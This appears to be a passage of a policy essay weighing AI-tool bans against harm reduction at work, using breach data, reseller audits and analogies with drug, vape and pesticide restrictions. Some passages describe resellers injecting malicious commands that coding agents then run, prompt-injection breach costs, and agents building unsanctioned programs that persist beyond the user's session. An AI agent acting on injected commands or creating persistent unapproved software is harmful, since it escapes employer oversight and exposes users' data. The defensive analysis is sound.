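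The added risk of using a personal account depends on the data. Polishing a press release carries almost no added risk, but the risk can be serious with a patient's notes. OpenAI tells personal users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review, and lets authorised staff see content when they need to. It also offers healthcare customers an agreement to support their compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A doctor with a personal account has no such agreement, so pasting in the notes may breach a legal duty even if nobody at OpenAI reads them.

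### Mistakes nobody notices

An employer that can see a mistake can ask the employee to delete the file, warn the client and change a password. The cost of finding out late is hard to say, but studies of data breaches give a rough idea. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed their staff, and IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. Breaches that took more than 200 days to find and contain cost an average of $5.01 million, 29% more than the $3.87 million average for quicker ones. Some of that difference is probably because large, complicated breaches take longer to deal with.

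Breaches involving shadow AI lasted 247 days, only six days longer than the average breach. The organisations' own security teams found 57% of them, compared with 50% of breaches in general. The study could include only breaches that someone had discovered, so these figures could make shadow AI look easier to detect than it is.

The Australian infrastructure operators could address staff's AI use when they could see it. Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts of regulatory submissions to public chatbots. One organisation's logs showed "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT, and another's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several organisations responded by training and talking to staff instead of disciplining them. One manager said that if the same people had used their phones, "we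 can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations".

Most of these incidents were minor. One manager called them "real benign stuff", and another said that the few people with access to the most sensitive systems were well trained. If typical use does so little harm, the total could stay small even if hiding the use tripled the harm per use. The restriction would have backfired by the break-even test, but preventing that might not be worth much effort.

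Hidden use can also let more errors through. A manager who knows that a chatbot drafted a report may check its sources, while one who thinks a trusted colleague wrote it may not. Suppose one AI draft in 20 contains a serious error and the author catches half of these. If an informed reviewer catches half of the rest and an uninformed one catches a quarter, an error gets through in 1.25% of drafts when the use is open and about 1.9% when it is hidden, which is 1.5 times as many.

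The real ratio could be lower. Someone breaking a rule has a reason to check the draft carefully, since an invented citation would expose them. Staff may also trust an approved tool too much because their employer chose it. Reviewers don't always know about permitted use either. He and Bu found that authors hardly ever disclosed using AI, even though most journals with a policy allowed it.

### What IBM's breach costs show

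IBM's study is the usual source for the claim that shadow AI is expensive. In the 2025 edition, 20% of the breached organisations reported an incident involving shadow AI and another 11% were unsure. The average breach cost $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. People often quote the $670,000 difference as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI, but some of those breaches may have had nothing to do with AI. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only 4% above the overall average of $4.44 million.

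The next edition, which IBM announced in *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that the share of organisations with a shadow AI incident more than doubled to 43%, and that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million. If those made up 43% of all breaches, the others cost about $4.69 million on average, so a breach involving shadow AI was 15% more expensive. The same calculation for 2025 gives 5%.

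Neither edition shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Organisations with a lot of it probably differ in other ways, such as how well they staff their security teams. In 2025, those with a serious shortage of security staff paid $5.22 million per breach, compared with $3.65 million for the rest. If 70% of the organisations with high levels of shadow AI had such a shortage, and only 27% of the others did, this alone would produce the $670,000 gap. A very costly breach could also make a company more likely to discover its shadow AI, because it would investigate the breach more thoroughly.

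IBM also says that its sample isn't random and probably favours organisations with more mature security programmes. Researchers estimated the costs from interviews, not company accounts. Emerging Europe notes that IBM sells the kinds of security products that its findings support.

The figures are even less informative about bans, because much of the shadow AI use in the study was probably not forbidden. In 2025, 63% of the organisations had no AI policy or were still writing one.

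There is also a gap between the cost of a breach and the harm of a use. For data breaches, the ratio in the break-even test is

h_r / h_p = (p_r / p_p) × (c_r / c_p)

where p is the chance that one use leads to a breach and c is what the breach costs. IBM's data bear on c, but every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so they can't show how much likelier one becomes when staff use unapproved tools.

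IBM's and Netskope's figures can't be combined into a useful estimate of p, because IBM's two kinds of incident aren't comparable and many personal accounts aren't shadow AI. In IBM's 2025 study, 20% of organisations reported a shadow AI incident and 13% reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications. At about that time, 78% of the AI users in Netskope's data had personal accounts and 25% had company ones. Dividing the incident figures by the account figures makes personal accounts look half as risky as company accounts. A year later, the incident figures were 43% and 21%, and the account figures were 47% and 62%. The same calculation then makes personal accounts look 2.7 times as risky, but the accounts can't have changed that much in a year.

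### Agents that act for the user

An agent can read files, run commands and install software with the permissions of the person who started it. An accountant who asks one to tidy a spreadsheet may give it access to every ledger the accountant can open. It could delete a file or expose one the accountant never meant to share.

Canale and Soulis point out that agents also write scripts, schedule tasks and install connections to other services without the employer's approval. These can keep running after the employee has stopped using the agent, so even a ban that everyone obeys doesn't remove what the agents have already built.

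Canale and Soulis argue that unsanctioned software could grow exponentially because agents sometimes build other agents. If every 100 unsanctioned programs lead to 10 new ones a month and the employer removes 5, the total grows by 5% a month and doubles in a little over a year. If the employer removes 15, the total shrinks. They present their model as an argument rather than a measurement, and nobody seems to know the real rates. But it shows why finding these programs matters more than finding unsanctioned chatbot use did, since an unnoticed conversation doesn't produce more conversations.

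Unsanctioned agents may still be rare outside software development. The Australian managers reported no sign of them, and one said of the shadow AI there, "It's just chat". The managers could have missed some, since a few also said their administrators could install whatever they liked. Agents are much more common among developers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of developers had installed at least one connector that lets an agent use outside tools or data. Some employers will have approved these connectors.

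An unapproved agent can do a lot of harm without having a high harm ratio, because the approved agent may be dangerous too. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, only 40% of breached organisations said they used access controls on their AI models and data. If an employer lets its approved agent open every file the employee can open and keeps no record of what it does, an unapproved agent is only slightly worse. The ratio is high when an employer confines its agent to a few folders, logs each action and requires a person to confirm deletions. Such an employer has the most to lose if a restriction pushes staff towards their own agents.

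Unapproved AI use can expose less data than an approved cloud service. Some people run an open model on their own laptop, so their prompts never reach an AI provider. The employer still can't check the model's answers or what an agent built on it does to files.

### Unofficial resellers

People a provider won't serve can buy access through a reseller, which forwards their requests to the model and sends back the answers. Others use resellers to save money. The buyer has to trust that the reseller uses the model it advertises.

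In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three popular resellers that offered eight models each. They asked each of the 24 services a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed. Two of the three services selling GPT-5 answered more like a small open model from China. The method was right 96% of the time on services whose true model the researchers knew, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

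The researchers also gave the models questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers, yet it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. The resellers may have been using the right model with different settings, or something else may have gone wrong. Either way, a buyer with a medical question would be more likely to get bad advice than someone using the official service.

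This is one of the few direct comparisons of harm between a permitted channel and an unofficial one. The error rate was about 16% through the permitted channel and 63% through the unofficial one, or 3.9 times as high. If every error did the same harm and everyone who got around a block used such a service, the block would have to stop about three quarters of use before it reduced harm from errors. But this was the worst result. In tests of mathematics and science, the reseller with the most consistent results scored on average less than three percentage points below the official services.

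*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), a larger audit, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the official models reliably answer and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave answers noticeably different from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Different answers don't prove that a reseller swapped the model, since it could also have changed the instructions or reused old answers.

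When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had switched between passing and failing, so a buyer can't rely on a single check for long. The researchers tested from the United States and chose resellers with English websites that took cards or PayPal, so their results may not apply to the services that people in China use.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that resellers can also read the full text of every prompt and answer that passes through their service. A dishonest reseller could keep this text, and no outside test can rule that out. It could also alter an answer before passing it on. This is most dangerous with a coding agent, which may run an altered command with all the developer's permissions.

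*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 services that pass on requests to AI models. Nine of the services inserted malicious commands, and 18 misused customers' login credentials. Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, but their requests were simple and might not have triggered an attack. In their first round of testing, four resellers returned instructions for an agent to use a tool even though the researchers had switched tools off.

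Few office workers are likely to look for a reseller after a chatbot ban when they can open a free account on their phone. Resellers matter more for geographic blocks, and for developers who want cheap access to a model. But even a small share of use through resellers can raise the average harm per use. If 95 of every 100 remaining uses are as harmful as before and 5 go through a reseller that makes them ten times as harmful, the average remaining use is 1.45 times as harmful as before. A block would then have to stop about 31% of use to keep total harm from rising.

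### Incidents with approved tools

Permitted use also leads to breaches. In IBM's 2026 study, 21% of organisations reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier, and 92% of those organisations lacked proper access controls. Prompt injection attacks on these systems cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $5.39 million for breaches involving shadow AI. The comparison is loose, because a company's customer service bot has access to different data from an employee's personal chatbot, but it is a reason not to assume that h_p is low.

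One of the Australian organisations had a privacy breach when someone shared code containing personal information with a public AI tool. The organisation had no blanket ban because it hadn't seen enough risk to justify one. It shows staff an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive data, though it may have added this after the breach. As in the Samsung leaks, people were allowed to use the tool but shared information they shouldn't have.

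Approved products can also contain AI features that nobody has assessed for risk. Other managers in the study said that software suppliers had switched on such features in products the organisation already used. A survey would count using these features as approved use, though it may be no safer than a careful person's use of a personal account.

### Tasks with a high or low ratio

Nobody appears to have measured the harm ratio for workplace AI. To do so, researchers would need to follow similar tasks on approved and unapproved tools and count the leaks and errors from each. The evidence so far covers parts of it, such as the cost of a breach or the error rate of a few resellers.

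For most everyday tasks, the ratio is probably close to 1. Rewording a public announcement or explaining a spreadsheet formula does little harm, whichever account is used. The ratio is also close to 1 for more sensitive work if staff were already using personal accounts before the restriction.

The ratio is probably high when a restriction takes away a good approved tool that handles sensitive data. If a hospital withdraws a chatbot covered by a privacy agreement, staff could put patient notes into accounts with no such agreement. A software company that withdraws a closely monitored coding agent faces a similar risk if its developers switch to one that runs through a cheap reseller.

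In the crowd-work experiment, telling workers not to use AI stopped about a quarter of use, which gives a break-even ratio of 1.3. A workplace ban that did no better would still reduce harm from rewording announcements, where the ratio might be 1.1. But at the hospital, it would greatly increase harm if notes on a personal account were five times as harmful as notes in the approved chatbot. In that case, a ban would have to stop more than 80% of use to reduce harm.

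## What prohibition and harm reduction in other fields show

Nobody appears to have measured total harm before and after an AI ban, but researchers have measured total harm, or something close to it, for restrictions on alcohol, opioids, vapes and pesticides. Critics of AI bans can cite alcohol Prohibition or the rise in heroin deaths after a painkiller became harder to misuse, while supporters can cite Sri Lanka, where suicides fell after the government banned certain pesticides.

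### Alcohol Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. There are no public records of bootleggers' sales, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by Miron and Zwiebel, estimates consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. If the law caused the whole fall, the deterred share dropped from 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the break-even ratio dropped from 3.3 to about 1.5.

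So a lot of people stopped drinking, at least at first. The statistics measure harms rather than litres, so if illegal liquor killed more people per litre than legal drink had, the extra deaths would make consumption look higher than it was. Because the figures would include those deaths, the harm to drinkers probably fell, though the figures leave out other harms, such as the growth of organised crime.

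It is less clear that Prohibition caused the drop in drinking. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, but we would expect a jump if the ban had still been reducing it. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition may even have increased drinking. He suggests three explanations: drinkers cared little about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or bootleggers avoided so much tax and regulation that prices didn't rise much.

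Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* treats the slow recovery in drinking after repeal as a success, on the grounds that Prohibition had changed people's habits. Both readings fit the numbers. It also notes that Prohibition followed a century of campaigning against alcohol and a wave of successful state referendums, so drinking might have fallen without a national law. Employers' bans on ChatGPT have not followed a comparable movement against the tool.

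Opponents of prohibition also argue that bans favour more potent products, an effect they call the *iron law of prohibition*. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from a think tank that opposes prohibition, explains that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and whiskey is easier to hide than beer. The price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits. According to the Cato Institute, people drank more spirits than before Prohibition. But price rises this large are hard to reconcile with Miron's suggestion that prices barely rose, so critics of Prohibition can't easily use both arguments.

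The iron law of prohibition may work in the opposite direction for AI. A chatbot on a phone is the easiest AI tool to hide, and it can do less damage than an agent with access to the files on a company laptop. If employees choose whatever is easiest to hide, a ban should push them towards the less powerful tool.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush and withdrew the original. Patients could still take the drug as prescribed, while self-reported misuse fell by about 40% over four years.

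The new pill reached the whole country at once, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been high, and the pill should have mattered more, with states where misuse had been low. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths had been about equally common in both groups of states and had followed the same trend, but after the change they rose much faster where misuse had been high. For every percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

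Other researchers had doubted this explanation because heroin use began to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise from 2007, but point out that it can't account for the sudden acceleration. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the growth in heroin deaths, which is evidence that a wider crackdown on opioids was not the cause.

Counting only heroin deaths makes the new pill look more harmful than it was. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths up to 2013, because a fall in deaths from other opioids largely offset the rise in heroin deaths. By that measure, the restriction did not backfire, but it didn't save lives either, despite its large effect on misuse.

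Few people need to switch drugs to produce this result. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, which Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. That is only about 23% of the whole group, but heroin is far more dangerous. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating addiction might work better.

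### Flavoured vapes and cigarettes

Several American states restrict the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes, mainly to make vaping less attractive to young people. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) analysed surveys of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 between 2016 and 2023. The restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2, compared with trends in other states. Weighting the sample to match the population changed these figures to 3.4 and 3.0.

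Experts in a survey they cite estimate, on average, that vaping is 37% as harmful to health as smoking. If a daily smoker suffers one unit of harm, then among 100 young adults the restriction removes 1.3 units of harm from vaping (3.6 × 0.37) and adds 2.2 from smoking. It would reduce total harm only if vaping were more than 61% as harmful as smoking, or 88% with the weighted figures. If the estimates are right, this is the clearest example of a restriction backfiring among these cases.

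One reason for doubt is that smoking was falling everywhere, so an "increase" here means a smaller fall than expected. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found more smoking than expected among young adults. Between 2019 and 2023, their smoking rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8% in states with restrictions and from 12.1% to 6.3% in states without them. The fall in percentage points was twice as large in the states without restrictions, but those states started with nearly twice the smoking rate. The proportional falls were similar, at 43% with restrictions and 48% without.

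Friedman and her colleagues checked for this problem by leaving out the ten states with the most smoking, and their results barely changed. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) also avoids the problem by measuring proportional changes, and found that provincial restrictions in Canada raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) used American sales data and found that people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every vape pod the restrictions stopped them buying.

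Some people therefore seem likely to switch to cigarettes, though how many is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found no change in smoking among adults aged 25 or over. An earlier review of 30 studies, *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, found mixed effects on smoking.

Many vapers also switched to tobacco-flavoured vapes, which were still legal. In Washington, New York and Rhode Island, extra sales of these vapes made up for 41% to 49% of the lost sales, according to *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*.

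### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and pesticide poisoning accounted for about 80% of the deaths. Between 2008 and 2011 the government, which had already banned other pesticides, phased out three particularly dangerous ones. Using police records, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) found in *Suicide prevention through means restriction* that the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, while the rate by all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. The overall rate fell by 21%.

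Substitution looks larger when one compares these figures with the trend before the bans. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than that trend predicted and 394 more by other methods, so switching may have offset about 42% of that reduction. (The paper's text gives 645 instead of 394, but 394 fits better with its estimate for all suicides.) There were still about 495 fewer suicides overall that year than the trend predicted.

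Knipe and colleagues point out that most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive. A person in a brief crisis may use whatever poison is in the house, and is more likely to survive a less toxic one. The bans could therefore have saved lives even if just as many people had poisoned themselves. In the break-even test, d could be zero, but h_r would be lower than h_p. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* reports that bans of this kind in Sri Lanka and elsewhere had no measurable effect on agricultural productivity, so farmers seem to have lost little.

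India banned one highly hazardous pesticide in 2011 but left many others on sale. *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* reports a small but significant fall in suicides and suggests that the effect would have been larger if other lethal products had been harder to find.

Other places have had success like Sri Lanka's. In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review of poison restrictions, pesticide suicides fell in 19 of 23 studies. Rates of suicide by other methods did not rise in any of the six places where the review could compare them.

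### Crime that doesn't move next door

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street cameras. Together, the evaluations made 574 checks for whether the measures displaced crime to other places, times or types of crime, or reduced it there too. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, while in 27% crime also fell where nobody had added protection. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of measures covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

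Burglaries fell across the Kirkholt housing estate after only some of its homes received extra protection, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The Center suggests that offenders often don't know how far new measures reach and overestimate the risk.

The Center also cautions that the percentages are only a general guide, because the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement. An evaluation can also miss displacement that nobody thought to look for. For example, if a burglar takes up online fraud, the police record fewer burglaries and no new crime nearby.

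Employees may likewise overestimate what their employer can see. Someone who hears that the company monitors chatbot use on laptops might also avoid using chatbots on a phone. But an employee can find out what is monitored by asking colleagues, while a burglar who guesses wrong may go to prison. In Jiang and colleagues' study of internet monitoring, the effect on private browsing had disappeared after four months, so any such benefit for AI may not last.

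### Harm reduction

The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2013) defines harm reduction as policies, programmes and practices to reduce the harms of drug use "in people unable or unwilling to stop". The aim is to prevent harm rather than drug use itself. The idea became widely discussed when HIV started to spread among people who inject drugs.

A needle exchange gives people who inject drugs sterile needles and syringes, often with advice and a referral to other services. Even if they inject the same drug as often as before, each injection is safer because they are less likely to share a needle with someone who has HIV. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* counts 93 countries with needle exchanges and 18 with rooms where people can take drugs under supervision.

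Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, examined 13 systematic reviews covering 133 studies. They concluded that needle exchange reduces HIV transmission and risky injecting, but found mixed results for hepatitis C. Programmes worked better when they reached more people and came with other services. Most of the studies were low quality, and Fernandes and colleagues judged only two of the 13 reviews to have a low risk of bias. Almost none of the studies were randomised trials, so places that opened a needle exchange may also have differed in other ways.

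Harm reduction is compatible with a ban. A needle exchange can operate where heroin is illegal, and the 2013 statement describes harm reduction as a complement to efforts to reduce drug use. The newer page is more critical of prohibition. It includes the harm caused by drug laws as something to reduce, and presents harm reduction as an alternative to approaches that try to end drug use. Harm reduction for AI could therefore mean keeping a ban and advising those who break it, or dropping the ban because of the damage it does.

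Opponents of harm reduction worry that it increases the activity by normalising it. Harm Reduction International replies that it does not promote or encourage drug use. That is the programmes' intention, but people could still take clean needles as a sign of approval. Whether total harm rises depends on how much use grows and how much safer each use becomes. If sterile needles halve the harm of each injection, people would have to inject more than twice as often before total harm rose. But if advice on using a personal AI account makes each use only 20% less harmful, total harm rises if use grows by more than 25%.

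Vaping illustrates both sides of this argument, because it is safer than smoking and many people took it up. In the 31 states for which Friedman and her colleagues had complete data, daily vaping among young adults rose from 2.5% to 9.5% between 2016 and 2023, while daily smoking fell from 10.2% to 3.5%. The share who currently used either product hardly changed, from 21.1% to 20.5%. If vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking, the harm from daily use fell by more than a third. But harm might have fallen further without vapes if some new vapers would otherwise have used neither product.

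### Conditions for harmful displacement

| Restriction | Main substitute | Danger of the substitute | Obstacle to switching | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol Prohibition | Illegal drink, especially spirits | Probably higher | Finding an illegal seller | Drinking fell steeply, then partly recovered |
| Harder-to-crush OxyContin | Heroin | Much higher | Finding a dealer | No net change in overdose deaths |
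| Limits on flavoured vapes | Cigarettes | About 2.7 times as high | Almost none | Less vaping, more smoking than expected |
| Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka | Other pesticides and methods | Lower for other pesticides | Whatever is out of reach in a crisis | Fewer suicides |
| Protection against crime | Other targets | Similar | Effort and the risk of arrest | Displacement in about a quarter of checks |

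The danger of the substitute seems to matter more than the number of people who switch. In Sri Lanka, switching may have offset 42% of the fall in pesticide suicides, but many people survived. In the OxyContin survey, only about 23% switched to heroin, yet heroin deaths offset the whole benefit nationally.

The restrictions also differed in which product they targeted. Sri Lanka banned the most dangerous pesticides and left safer ones on sale, so switching to another pesticide usually reduced the harm. Flavour restrictions made the safer nicotine product less attractive and left cigarettes on sale in the same shops.

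People with a strong enough demand may switch to an alternative even when switching is hard. Heroin is illegal and hard to buy safely, but people dependent on opioids sought it out anyway. People acting on impulse are much less likely to switch, because the impulse may pass before they find another method. The chance of detection should matter most to people who could easily go without the activity. It presumably deters a casual burglar more than someone who needs money for drugs, and it doesn't deter adult vapers from buying cigarettes, which is legal.

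### How AI tools compare

Demand for AI at work is widespread but usually not desperate. Losing access to a chatbot doesn't cause physical withdrawal, and in the crowd-work experiment, an instruction not to use AI cut its use by about a quarter. Demand is closer to dependence where workloads are already based on staff using AI.

The substitute for a banned AI tool is closer to the original than in any of the other cases. A personal ChatGPT account can offer the same model as the company's account, while a cigarette delivers nicotine in a different form from a vape. Switching is also easy and hard to detect, which suggests that an AI ban will displace use more than an extra lock displaces burglary.

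The danger of the substitute varies more. An employer's withdrawal of a chatbot with good data protection resembles a restriction on flavoured vapes, because it removes the safer product and leaves the riskier one available. Blocking unofficial resellers while official services remain available is more like Sri Lanka's bans. The comparison with heroin fails where a company has never supplied a tool, because staff who disobey a ban mostly keep using the same chatbot.

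The harms of AI are also harder to compare with one another. Deaths provide a common measure in drug policy, but no obvious measure covers both a leaked contract and an invented legal citation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The objection that harm reduction normalises a behaviour is weaker for AI use than for drinking or smoking, because employers often want what AI use produces, whereas health ministries rarely count more drinking or smoking as a gain. If advice on safe use persuades more staff to use a chatbot, that may be a benefit as well as a risk.

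Unsanctioned AI use often puts someone other than the user at risk. Harm reduction gives great weight to the choices of people who use drugs, who bear much of the danger themselves. A patient whose doctor pastes medical notes into a personal AI account hasn't chosen that risk. The difference isn't absolute, since needle exchange also protects the sexual partners of people who inject, and smoking harms bystanders. But the case for harm reduction in AI has to rest on evidence that it makes patients and clients safer.

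Advice is also harder to offer inside a company. A health service can give drug users clean needles and leave arrests to the police, but in many companies the security team would have to both advise staff and enforce the rules. That would make it hard to follow Harm Reduction International's principle of working with people without judgement or coercion, unless someone else gave the advice or the company promised not to punish those who asked for it.

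An employer can also supply a safer version of the tool itself. The equivalent in drug policy is methadone, which doctors prescribe to treat dependence on heroin or other opioids. This kind of treatment is available in 94 countries, but methadone gives many people less of what they wanted from heroin. An approved chatbot can run the same model as the personal account it replaces, so the employee may lose only privacy from the employer.

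## What this means for deployment policy

The effect of restricting AI depends on what an employer's own staff do with it and what they would use instead, so the employer can't base its decision on another company's rule. It can find out most of this before it writes a policy.

### A procedure for employers

An employer should start with the task and the data it needs. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Australia's Department of Finance decides which AI tools its staff may use by the classification of the data, not by task. That protects privacy, but a wrong drug dose, for example, is dangerous even if the prompt names no patient. The employer should therefore ask separately what would happen if the data leaked and what would happen if the answer were wrong.

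It then needs an estimate of current use, including use it can't see. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, surveyed 2,108 general practitioners (GPs) for *How are GPs using AI?*, and 28% said they used AI in their clinical practice. Of all the GPs, 13% used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. A count of only the practice-provided tools would have missed about two in five of the GPs using AI.

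The next step is to ask staff what they would do if they weren't allowed to use AI tools. The machine learning conference ICML did this before setting its 2026 rules for peer reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74 of the 500 past reviewers surveyed replied. The organisers concluded that disobedience under a uniform ban would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and that a ban would hamper many reviewers, so they offered two policies instead of one. They advised taking the answers "with a giant grain of salt". Employers should treat their staff's answers with the same caution, since the crowd workers' answers made a ban look far more effective than it was.

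In Microsoft's British survey, 41% said they used unapproved tools because they were used to them in their personal lives, and 28% said it was because their company provided no approved option. Buying an approved tool deals with the second reason, but it won't change people's habits unless the tool is about as convenient as the one they already use. DNV recommends making the approved service easier to access than the unofficial one.

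If a safe enough alternative exists, the employer should supply it before restricting anything else. If none exists, the employer should check who would lose most from a ban. Cha and colleagues interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that disallowed generative AI. One participant described having to choose between using it "behind the scenes" and being slower than colleagues. Staff like these may need an exception, and in some countries the law may require one.

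The employer can then restrict only the uses of outside tools that could do serious harm. It hardly needs a rule against asking a consumer chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula, and every unnecessary rule uses up some of the compliance budget.

After about six months, the organization should repeat the survey, including people who don't use AI and adding a question about personal phones. If it introduces the restriction in randomly chosen departments first, it can compare them with the others. ICML's *LLM Policy* uses random assignment for a similar purpose. A restriction should also expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, because Samsung's "temporary" ban lasted three years.

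### An invented example: AI note-taking in a hospital

A hospital employs 400 doctors and supplies no AI tool. Some of the doctors use chatbots or transcription apps on personal accounts to draft notes about their patients. The hospital could openly permit this, ban AI altogether, or supply an approved note-taking tool and forbid staff to enter patient data into any other. Suppose that:

- 15% of the doctors use outside tools, which is the share of GPs in the Nuffield Trust's survey who used tools they had found themselves. These 60 doctors each write 50 notes a week with AI, or 3,000 in total, and open permission would not change that number.
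- A note written with an outside tool does one unit of harm on average, over and above the harm from a note written without AI. Data exposure makes up 0.8 of this and extra errors make up 0.2.
- A full ban stops a quarter of use, about as much as the instruction did in the crowd-work experiment.
- A note that breaks a rule is 1.2 times as harmful, because doctors hide it and don't ask for advice.
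- The approved tool triples AI use to 9,000 notes a week, and a tenth of these still go through outside tools.
- The approved tool reduces data exposure by 90% per note. Training and better checking halve the extra errors, so an approved note does 0.18 units of harm.

Open permission then causes 3,000 units of harm a week. The full ban leaves 2,250 notes, which cause 2,700 units. The ban reduces harm because these notes are only 1.2 times as harmful as those under open permission, below the break-even ratio of 1.33.

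Use rises with the approved tool, so the deterred share is negative, at −2, and the break-even ratio is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. For total harm to fall, the average AI note therefore has to be less than a third as harmful as before. The 900 outside notes cause 1,080 units of harm and the 8,100 approved ones cause 1,458, for a total of 2,538, or 0.28 per note. The approved tool has the lowest total harm, but only by a small margin. The table shows the weekly harm when one assumption changes at a time.

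| Changed assumption | Open permission | Full ban | Approved tool and limited ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,538 |
| The full ban stops half of use | 3,000 | 1,800 | 2,538 |
| Breaking a rule makes a note 1.5 times as harmful | 3,000 | 3,375 | 2,808 |
| The approved tool doesn't reduce errors | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3,348 |
| A quarter of AI notes still go through outside tools | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3,915 |
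| The approved tool only doubles use | 3,000 | 2,700 | 1,692 |

The result is most sensitive to the share of notes that still go through outside tools. The full ban does less harm than the approved tool if that share is 12% instead of 10%, or if the ban stops 30% of use instead of 25%. A pilot in a few wards could measure the share still going through outside tools and show whether the approved tool makes fewer errors. The error rate matters because a contract about data storage doesn't prevent errors, and there would be more opportunities for them with three times as many notes.

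The time saved may decide such a close case. If each AI note saves three minutes, the approved tool saves 450 hours a week, while under the full ban, doctors who disobey it save about 113. Even if the approved tool doesn't reduce errors, it causes 648 more units of harm than the ban and saves about 340 more hours. The hospital would have to decide whether saving half an hour of a doctor's time is worth one more unit of harm, which is the average harm from one note written in a personal account. Patients would bear most of that harm, although they might also benefit from doctors having more time.

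Open permission isn't the best option in any row. It would be the best if breaking a rule made notes 1.5 times as harmful and the approved tool didn't reduce errors. Even then, the hospital's duty of confidentiality would probably rule it out.

### Official guidance

Governments face the same choice with their own staff. They agree that staff shouldn't enter sensitive data into public chatbots, but disagree about whether staff may use them for routine work.

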